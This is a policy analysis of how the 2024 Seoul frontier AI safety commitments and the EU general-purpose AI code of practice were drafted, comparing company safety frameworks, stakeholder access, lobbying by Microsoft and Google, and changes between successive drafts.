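The third outcome is transparency. Under commitment VII, companies publish how they are implementing the earlier commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models, frameworks and compliance, so a company can meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

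### What the signatories borrowed

Each of the eight commitments had a precedent in at least two of the three company frameworks that existed by then.

| Seoul commitment | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Test at every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months | Test at every 2x increase, and before, during and after training | Aim to test at every 6x increase and every three months of fine-tuning |
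| II. Set thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Four risk levels in four categories | Critical Capability Levels in four domains |
| III. Plan safeguards | Security and deployment measures for each level | Tighter security from "high" risk upwards; other safeguards case by case | Graded menus of security and deployment measures |
| IV. Stop if necessary | Pause training until protections are ready | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", after safeguards | Put deployment or development on hold, or add "additional protocols" |
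| V. Keep improving | Define level 4 before training a level 3 model | Refine the levels and look for unknown risks | Review periodically and add levels |
| VI. Internal accountability | A responsible officer; board approval of changes | Advisory group; chief executive decides; board may overrule | No decision-maker named |
| VII. Public transparency | Publish test results where possible | A regularly updated scorecard of risks | Publish substantive revisions "as appropriate" |
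| VIII. Outside involvement | Outside experts help to design and run tests | Independent audits of test results | "Exploring" when to alert authorities and how to involve others |

The sequence of test, threshold, safeguard and halt is the core of both responsible scaling policies and the Seoul text. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

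The wording comes more from British officials. The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI shares 16 consecutive words with the one in the government's October 2023 paper. Both documents also use the term "residual risk", whereas OpenAI wrote of "post-mitigation" risk. The Seoul text uses none of the companies' own labels, such as safety levels or critical capabilities. Most likely, then, ARC Evals and Anthropic supplied the structure, and officials put it into general language that any company could sign.

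The Seoul agreement was tougher than the 2023 British paper in one important respect: companies promised outright to stop, whereas officials had suggested only that they prepare to pause. Google DeepMind's framework, published the previous week, was less definite because the company could respond to a warning by designing a more precise test. Companies without a framework had not made such a promise in writing before.

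The agreement was weaker than the British paper on outside scrutiny. The paper's test that different observers should agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold was reduced to a footnote stating that "it should be possible to assess" whether it had. The agreement also omitted the suggestions that companies inform governments when a model reaches a threshold and again before release. It left out independent audits too, although OpenAI had already promised to have its test results audited. These changes all leave more of the judgement to the developer, which is consistent with industry influence, but no public evidence shows that a company asked for them. Officials may have trimmed the text themselves so that 16 very different companies would accept it within a few months.

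### The decisions left to each company

The most important decision is where to set the thresholds, and the three existing frameworks already set them differently. For biological weapons, a model reached OpenAI's "high" level if it gave meaningfully improved help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate course. Google DeepMind's threshold was significant help to a non-expert. Anthropic's was whether a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophe compared with existing sources of information. Three teams could apply these definitions to the same model, reach different conclusions and all comply with the Seoul text.

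Each company also decides which dangers to track. OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion, while the other two did not. Google DeepMind left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risks but left open the possibility of adding them later. The Seoul text does not list risks that every framework must cover, so it is less specific on this point than the White House pledges, which name five dangers.

After setting a threshold, the company also judges whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough, since commitment IV says "they assess". If a test at Anthropic gave a warning, the company would first analyse whether the test had been "overly conservative", and could replace it if so. This is sensible scientific practice, since METR had warned that tests for these dangers were very new and might raise constant false alarms. But it means that the people with the most to lose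 from a pause would decide whether the alarm was false.

The signatories also left the timing of tests open. Anthropic's testing interval, measured in effective compute, was twice OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's was three times OpenAI's. More frequent testing costs more but is less likely to miss a sudden jump in ability. An outside standard-setter would probably have had to set an interval, or at least a maximum.

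Home governments are the main outside influence in the text. The signatories defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For nine of the original 16 companies, this was the United States. South Korea had two, Samsung and Naver. The UK had none, unless you count Google's London-based laboratory. The British government therefore had hardly any formal say over the signatories under the agreement it had sponsored.

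Companies are free to change their frameworks and have often done so. The third version of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026, was a "comprehensive rewrite", according to the company's list of updates as copied by Longterm Wiki.

### Who drafted the commitments

The two host governments described the process differently, the British as officials obtaining commitments from the industry and the South Korean as the industry writing them with official help. In its press release of 21 May 2024, the British government claimed to "have secured commitment" from the companies, together with South Korea. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. Half a year later Ilott and Leung, two leaders of the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote in *Our First Year* that "we secured commitments from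 16 AI companies". The policy archive AGORA classes the text as a private company's proposal, but this cataloguer's label tells us little about who wrote it.

Donelan met more than 50 senior business representatives on 14 May to discuss their hopes for the Seoul summit, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, copied by Longterm Wiki. A meeting that large, a week before the announcement, is unlikely to have been where anyone negotiated the clauses.

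Neither government appears to have published a draft, a list of drafters or the comments it received. Without these, outsiders cannot tell which company objected to what, or whether officials ever proposed common thresholds. It is also unclear how much the smaller signatories could influence a text based on the practices of three large ones. METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, praised the result in the press release, but their praise does not show that they helped write it.

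Several of those who welcomed the commitments saw them as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wrote that other regulatory measures "obviously" had to accompany them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Paris and New Delhi

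On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named two abilities that could pose such risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They planned to work out proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the French summit. Donelan said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set "thresholds where risks become severe".

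This would have given commitment II more force, because companies had agreed to align their thresholds with their home governments' international agreements. It would have had less effect on Zhipu, the one Chinese company among the original signatories, because China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported that the institute was still working with industry and other countries on specific thresholds. The institute was also about to hold a conference where developers could compare their safety policies.

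The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. *AI Policy Corner* (Wilhelm, 2025) noted that speakers there emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. This shift disappointed some civil society groups. The companies' deadline still had an effect, though not every signatory met it. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework on 4 February, with new provisions on models that might deceive their developers. OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on 7 February that relied on its existing framework.

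That same day, the British government added four companies to the list: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025) noted the increase in Chinese signatories. By joining, the four companies promised to publish a framework by a summit due to begin the following week.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments with wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The signatories included DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul text.

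At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, developers voluntarily pledged to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. These pledges respond to concerns in countries that had little part in the earlier texts. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they do not cover thresholds or halting development. The Seoul commitments remain in place for the 20 signatories.

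## How the EU code of practice was drafted and who had access

The EU code started from a law that was too general for companies to follow without more detail, whereas the White House and Seoul texts started from what companies were willing to promise. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents, but legislators did not specify which tests to run or how strong the safeguards should be. The EU usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which its standards bodies write by consensus over several years. The Act's duties would apply from August 2025, but the European Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models when the code was ready.

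Legislators settled on a code of practice only in the closed talks between the EU institutions at the end of 2023. The European Parliament had wanted to put specific requirements for general-purpose AI models into the Act, the governments in the EU Council had preferred to extend the rules for high-risk AI to them, and neither had proposed a code. The idea probably came from a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". France and Germany each had a domestic developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that would have to follow the rules.

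The EU AI Act gives providers a stronger claim to take part in drafting a code than anyone else. Under Article 56, the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, may invite all providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". Under the more cautious wording of Recital 116, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the office "could, where appropriate, consult" these other groups. Providers have no right to take part either, since the office "may" invite them but does not have to. They had a strong reason to accept an invitation, because the Commission could impose its own rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

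### The chairs and their drafts

In July 2024, after a letter from concerned lawmakers, Commissioner Thierry Breton promised an open call for participants, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). Drafting then took almost a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites applications and opens a public consultation |
| 18 September 2024 | The consultation closes with 427 submissions |
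| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |

The conditions for joining the drafting were easier for foreign companies to meet than for foreign civil society groups. Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU, while civil society groups had to have a presence there already and represent a wider group of people. Academics could apply from anywhere, but only as individuals.

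Participants chose among four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risks, which technical safeguards to use, and how companies should manage the risks internally. In each round, participants discussed the latest draft online and had about two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs then rewrote the draft. The office had planned three rounds of feedback but held four.

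Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, most of them computer scientists or specialists in AI governance, wrote the drafts. The AI Office selected them, required them to have no financial interest in the outcome and did not pay them. Unlike the committees that write European standards, the chairs did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules over stakeholders' objections. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "industry best practice" and the "expertise and experience of providers" among its sources, along with participants' feedback, research on AI governance and international approaches. The AI Office had named the Hiroshima Code as one of those approaches, so the companies' pledges of July 2023 could have influenced the European text indirectly.

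The office had considerable influence over the chairs. It wrote the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and added a box to the second draft suggesting that their discussion of what counts as a systemic risk might belong in the office's own guidelines. The office alone wrote the template that providers must use to summarise their training data, which is compulsory even though the code is not. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code, but participants had only one chance to comment on the template. National governments had much less influence, because their representatives on the EU's new AI Board were still organising themselves when the drafting began.

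Every chair signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the office's written approval. The public record is still much fuller than for the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments, since it includes three drafts and the names of their authors. But outsiders have had to rely largely on leaks and interviews to find out who asked the chairs for what.

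### Provider workshops and plenaries

The most detailed account of who had access is *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and LobbyControl, another campaign group. The groups interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained lobbying papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta. The papers show what companies wanted in the code, but the findings on access depend mostly on the interviews, and the groups did not state how many people they interviewed.

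Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office had announced these in its call, which described providers as the "main addressees" of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a reported list on which 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Apple and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the invited organisations. The roughly 350 other organisations that the office had approved could not attend.

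On its website, the European Commission promised to make the provider workshops transparent, for example by giving minutes to everyone in the plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received them. When a researcher requested documents after the code was finished, the Commission listed five sets of workshop minutes among its files. If these were from the provider workshops, the AI Office had the minutes and did not circulate them. This is perhaps the most damaging finding on access, because without minutes the other participants could not answer arguments that the companies had made in private.

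For the plenaries, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on which should be answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meeting. "The only option is reacting through emojis," said Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression. A few participants got speaking slots, but the deadline to apply could fall before the office had shared the document under discussion.

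The hundreds of organisations that were not providers far outnumbered those that were, which should in principle have helped them in a vote, but they had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants, did not receive one, and instead wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards.

Civil society groups asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. By then, van der Geest said, officials were telling them that only minor changes were possible. The timing matters more than the number of workshops, because groups that first speak to the drafters that late have missed the decisions about structure and scope.

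The pace also affected participants unequally. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the process, while large companies had policy teams. Between the second and third drafts, the number of general feedback forms in the Commission's files fell from about 229 to about 158, and responses to a separate form on risk assessment fell from about 150 to 107, both declines of roughly 30%. Some participants may have been exhausted, while others may have been satisfied or had nothing to add. The totals do not show which kinds of participants dropped out. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

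### The case for the process

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations involved, but this mattered little because the chairs could overrule a majority, and only providers had regular, live access to the chairs.

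Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). His account is difficult to reconcile with the office's call, which created a channel for providers alone.

A better defence is that the difference in treatment was justified. Only providers can sign the code, and they know most about how their models work. Article 56 also distinguishes between those who participate and those who support. The chairs could meet separately with anyone who asked, though it is unclear how many civil society groups got a meeting. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the office had included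 civil society though the Act did not require it to. These arguments support holding the workshops but do not explain why the minutes are missing.

Other observers were more positive about the process overall. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls it transparent and inclusive and recommends that other regulators learn from it, while noting complaints that the speed and technical difficulty kept people out. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), judges that the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" the drafting. The Commission evidently agreed, since it reports that it again appointed independent experts, this time six, for its next code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content. It also reports holding three rounds of consultation on that code with over 187 participants.

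### The last four months

Even sympathetic observers thought the process became less open towards the end. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had been transparent at first but became less so around the time of the third draft. No further draft was published between 11 March and 10 July 2025.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said on 30 June that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until earlier that year, and he and Oueslati admired the original design, which they called a "core innovation" of the code. After the code was published, several members of the European Parliament complained in a letter to the Commission that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while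 the Parliament was not consulted on significant changes to it. Caitlin Andrews reported on the letter for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

Neither account includes documents, and the lawmakers' use of "reportedly" suggests that they were relying on what others had told them. If the reports are correct, this access was more valuable than the workshops, because a company that sees a nearly final text can object to particular clauses while nobody else is in a position to defend them.

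Apart from their access, providers had leverage because the Commission wanted the largest developers to sign the code, and they could refuse. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some in the EU had made these signatures the measure of success, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They argued that the Commission was underestimating its position, since it could make the code generally valid without the companies' agreement. In April, the US government added to the pressure with a letter opposing the code.

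On publication day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Two industry associations were less enthusiastic, and one, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, still found it too prescriptive. Benifei said companies had nonetheless obtained "important concessions".

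### The complaint about the contractors

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: Wavestone, a French consultancy that led the consortium; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. In its call, the office had described such work as "logistical and administrative" and given consolidating participants' input as an example. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

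Summarizing the feedback was the most sensitive of these tasks, because whoever condensed the comments could have affected which ones the chairs noticed. The Commission received about 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone, and unpaid chairs with five weeks until the next draft would have found it hard to read them all closely. However, Corporate Europe Observatory gave no example of a slanted summary, and the chairs may also have read the originals.

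All three contractors had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French businesses adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS counted Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities. An earlier report said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. This may have been technically correct, because Wavestone could help other businesses use Copilot without having Microsoft as a client, but it would still have a commercial interest in Copilot's success.

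Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced on 4 June 2025 that they would take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected them. The tender excluded bidders with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance", so the complainants did not have to prove that anyone had distorted the work. They also had a precedent in the Ombudsman's 2020 warning about giving policy contracts to firms with a vested interest in the market concerned.

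Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, was more cautious. He told the two groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to an industry are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought these ties were not illegal but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

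Neither side has answered those questions in public. The Commission did not reply to the groups before they published their report, and the groups said it had not responded to follow-up questions by early June (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not respond. The Ombudsman did not appear to have published a decision on the complaint by early December 2026.

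In a separate case about who writes the EU's AI rules, the European Ombudsman examined whether the Commission should have required the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to disclose who sits on their AI committee and to ensure a balance of interests there. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case details published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). It did not concern the consultants who worked on the code.

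## What changed between drafts of the EU code

Providers had better access to the chairs than anyone else, but access does not guarantee influence. A more direct test is to compare what companies asked for with what the chairs did. This is possible because the Commission published three drafts before the final text and some of the companies' lobbying papers have since become public. Five subjects are especially useful for this comparison: the list of systemic risks, copyright, external evaluation (testing by people who do not work for the developer), the frequency of safety reports, and energy data. Companies got a good deal of what they asked for but lost some of the arguments they pressed hardest.

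### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. It does not list the risks that qualify, so the chairs had to do so. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 required a company to look for every listed risk in its model, decide what level of each would be unacceptable, and collect evidence on whether the model had reached that level.

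According to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the first draft, from November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. In its comments on that draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted the chairs to broaden the discrimination category and called the "large-scale" qualifier unnecessary.

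The chairs did not broaden the discrimination risk, but in December they kept it among the five risks that every provider had to assess. Their example was the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, which could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. They also added a weaker category, "additional risks for consideration", for dangers such as privacy infringements and major accidents. One published criterion for the main list was whether a major international text, such as the Hiroshima Code, already recognised the risk. Another was whether providers, scientists or others had shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed, so existing company practice was one way for a risk to qualify.

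Google and Microsoft then argued that discrimination belonged in the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found this request, identically worded, in papers both companies had submitted to EU governments. The shared wording is good evidence that the two competitors coordinated, or at least copied from a common source such as a trade association. It is not evidence of how the chairs reacted.

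In the third draft, released in March 2025, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration", as the companies had asked. Under this draft, providers had to assess that risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 pointed out that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

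Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) wrote that this change would limit outside assessors to the risks a provider had identified. It would also let providers argue, according to the letter, that they did not have to tell European companies building on their models about any optional risk they had not selected.

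The final text partly reversed this change. Torchio and Goodger welcome the removal of the two tiers and note that signatories must now systematically analyse whether other risks are systemic, including those connected with major accidents, child sexual abuse material and mental health. The broad types of risk they must consider include risks to fundamental rights. In practice a distinction remains, because every signatory must assess four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) but first decides whether any other risk is systemic.

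Discrimination is not one of the four risks, although the code still lists "discriminatory bias" as a tendency of models that may give rise to other risks. Google and Microsoft therefore got most of what they wanted. Providers no longer have to assess discrimination in every case, but they can't ignore it as easily as the third draft would have allowed. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to name discrimination as a risk in its own right.

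### Copyright

Industry lobbied hardest on copyright. In a paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, the employers' federation Business Europe called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A nonprofit representative told the Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The first draft already told companies to keep their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) away from pirated sources, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. The dispute was mainly about datasets that companies obtain from someone else. In the second draft, the chairs asked for "copyright due diligence" in three steps:

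1. The company would seek assurances from the supplier of a private dataset that it had complied with EU copyright law.
2. It would examine whether those assurances were plausible.
3. If they were insufficient, it would check the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

The measure did not require companies to check every work, but Google and Microsoft still objected that it would "reverse the burden of proof", because they would have to show they had complied before anyone accused them of infringement.

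In the third draft, the chairs replaced the three steps with a promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". This was a concession because the December draft required a company to try to assess the dataset, while the March draft only required it to try to obtain information about it. Corporate Europe Observatory slightly overstates the change by presenting it as a retreat from due diligence to reasonable efforts. The title of the December measure already began "Make reasonable efforts", and each step required only "reasonable and proportionate" efforts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* slightly understates the change by describing the new section as the core measures of the second draft in a "simplified and clearer form".

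The final code contains no separate duty to investigate datasets bought or downloaded from others. The companies obtained a weaker version of this duty in March and its deletion in July. The final text's rules on collecting data cover only crawlers that a company runs or has someone run on its behalf. Torchio and Goodger criticise this restriction because developers also acquire training data in other ways, for example from users of their platforms.

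The chairs weakened only part of the chapter. IAPP reported that signatories must not circumvent paywalls when they collect data, and that their crawlers must avoid websites known for publishing works without permission. The rule on model output became stricter in the final code. The December draft committed companies to "best efforts" to prevent a model from memorising works so closely that it reproduced them. The March draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to mitigate the risk of infringing output. The final code requires proportionate technical safeguards to prevent such output. The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse since the third draft, which suggests that the industry did not control the last round of drafting.

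### External evaluation and safety reports

Microsoft's requests are the easiest to follow because the German parliament's public lobby register contains several of its papers on the code. The two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* lists no author. According to the register's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent it to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025. On 8 April Microsoft sent the ministry a second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

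Some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter requirements for external evaluation, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. In the second draft, the chairs explained that providers had doubted whether there were enough qualified assessors and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime". The chairs kept the duty but limited it. A provider needed outside assessors before release only if it lacked the relevant expertise or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. If it looked for qualified assessors in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own tests. It could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

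The chairs cited the providers' objections as a reason for the change, which is better evidence of company influence than any similarity of wording. They also cited the opposing demand for mandatory testing as a reason to keep the duty.

In February, Microsoft objected to the second draft's rules on testing after release. The draft required companies to give outside researchers "non-restrictive" access, and a performance indicator set a target of 30 days from a formal request. Microsoft said this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict guidelines. The third draft narrowed third-party evaluations and removed all the performance indicators, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

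External assessment before and after release was still compulsory, and in April Microsoft asked the chairs to make it optional. It argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that few experts could do the work and that nobody had established criteria for a valid external test. The chairs refused. The final code requires outside evaluation of a new model with systemic risk unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators must also have free access to the model's most capable versions. Torchio and Goodger think the first exception may matter little, because companies have a commercial incentive to make each new model different from the last.

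Companies had more success with the frequency of safety reporting. The first draft called for continuous risk assessment but set no intervals. Under the second, companies would reassess each model on the market at least every six months and review, about as often, whether they had followed their safety framework and whether it was still adequate. Microsoft argued that these reviews would divert safety engineers to "producing redundant documentation", and wanted companies to report when a model's risks changed significantly.

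The third draft included an adequacy assessment for each model, due four weeks after a company first notified the AI Office about the model. Microsoft replied that training would usually still be under way by then, so any forecast of the model's risks would be premature and misleading. This technical objection is reasonable, but an early forecast would also have let the office react before the model was finished. The chairs dropped the assessment from the final text. Torchio and Goodger point out that regulators now receive the full report only when the company releases the model, which may be too late.

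The final code still sets fixed intervals for reviews and updates. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

The table shows what became of nine of Microsoft's requests.

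| Request | Made in | Result in the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Drop targets for the staff hours spent on safety testing | February | Granted |
| Delete the duty to check third-party datasets for copyright | February | Granted, after a weaker version in the third draft |
| Delete the duty to ensure lawful access to copyrighted works | February | Partly granted; it now applies only to web crawling |
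| End six-monthly adherence and adequacy assessments | February | Partly granted; frameworks yearly, reports on top models every six months |
| Drop "non-restrictive" access for evaluators after release | February | Largely refused |
| Delete the adequacy assessment due four weeks after notification | April | Granted |
| Make external assessment optional | April | Refused |
| Make harmful manipulation an optional risk | April | Refused |
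| Stop recording the computing power needed to run a model | February and April | Refused |

The first row refers to one of the second draft's most specific demands, which was that companies aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on tests of the most serious risks as they spent on their largest project unrelated to safety. Outsiders could have easily understood this target, but companies could perhaps have easily met it with unproductive hours. Microsoft thought it would discourage automation.

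In these nine requests, Microsoft mostly succeeded in removing paperwork, numerical targets and early deadlines, but mostly failed to remove duties that expose a model to outside scrutiny. The nine are a selection, so the proportion granted does not measure Microsoft's overall success rate.

Other companies and industry groups also saw an improvement. In Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". After the code was published, the software industry group BSA (2025) praised its protection of trade secrets, and Bitkom (2025), a German digital association, found the text simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic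 goals than the code had at the start, but it still worried about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets.

The Parliament also made some gains in the last round. Brando Benifei said that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but he was also among the members who complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment.

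### Other explanations for the same changes

The limits of the Act could explain several of the changes without any lobbying. Discrimination is arguably not "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models, because a small, outdated model that screens job applications can also discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the third draft's approach to roughly this interpretation, and rejects it. CDT argues that advanced models will greatly amplify existing risks because so many applications depend on them, and notes that the Act refers to international approaches that identify bias and discrimination as risks. The Hiroshima Code is one such approach, so the third draft was weaker on this point than a voluntary text with no signatories.

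The AI Office may have encouraged a narrow interpretation. In its box in the second draft, it stressed that every provider, including non-signatories, had to interpret "systemic risk" in the same way. Microsoft presented most of its requests as corrections to drafts that went beyond the Act. A chair who independently reached the same view of the law would have made the same deletions.

The US government was also pressing the EU to relax its rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. That month President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in carrying out the Act.

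The April letter can't have caused the chairs to move discrimination or soften the copyright duties, because they had done both by 11 March. It could have influenced the final text, in which the chairs dropped the adequacy assessments and a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. But the final text also has stricter rules on infringing output and no longer labels rights risks as optional, and the Commission refused to postpone the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If American pressure had an effect, it was uneven. The February threats came early enough to influence the third draft, although they concerned European digital rules in general.

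Meanwhile, the Commission had changed its priorities. It had abandoned a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the Paris summit to call for Europe to become a leading AI continent. At the same summit, a month before the third draft, Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs were formally independent, but they needed the Commission's approval for the code.

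The companies may also have contributed to this change. Meta and Google had publicly criticised the code a week before Virkkunen spoke, so political pressure and company lobbying are not entirely separate explanations.

Lastly, the chairs had their own reasons for changing the draft. In December they told readers that they had written the second draft quickly, that it was unfinished and that significant changes were likely. They also said then that a listed risk should be one that a model's developer could assess. Microsoft used this criterion in April when it argued that harmful manipulation did not meet it. A company that wants to persuade drafters will naturally borrow their reasoning, and the resulting similarity can be mistaken for the company's influence on the drafters.

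A match between a request and a later change does not prove that the request caused the change. Large companies ask for dozens of changes in each round, so some requests will match the next draft by chance. Companies could also learn in the provider workshops what the chairs were already considering, and then ask for it. Some changes in the companies' favour match no request in the papers. Neither of the two Microsoft papers mentions whistleblowers, for example. Microsoft also addressed the papers to a German ministry, which weakens them as evidence. The company presumably made similar arguments to the chairs, but the register does not record that.

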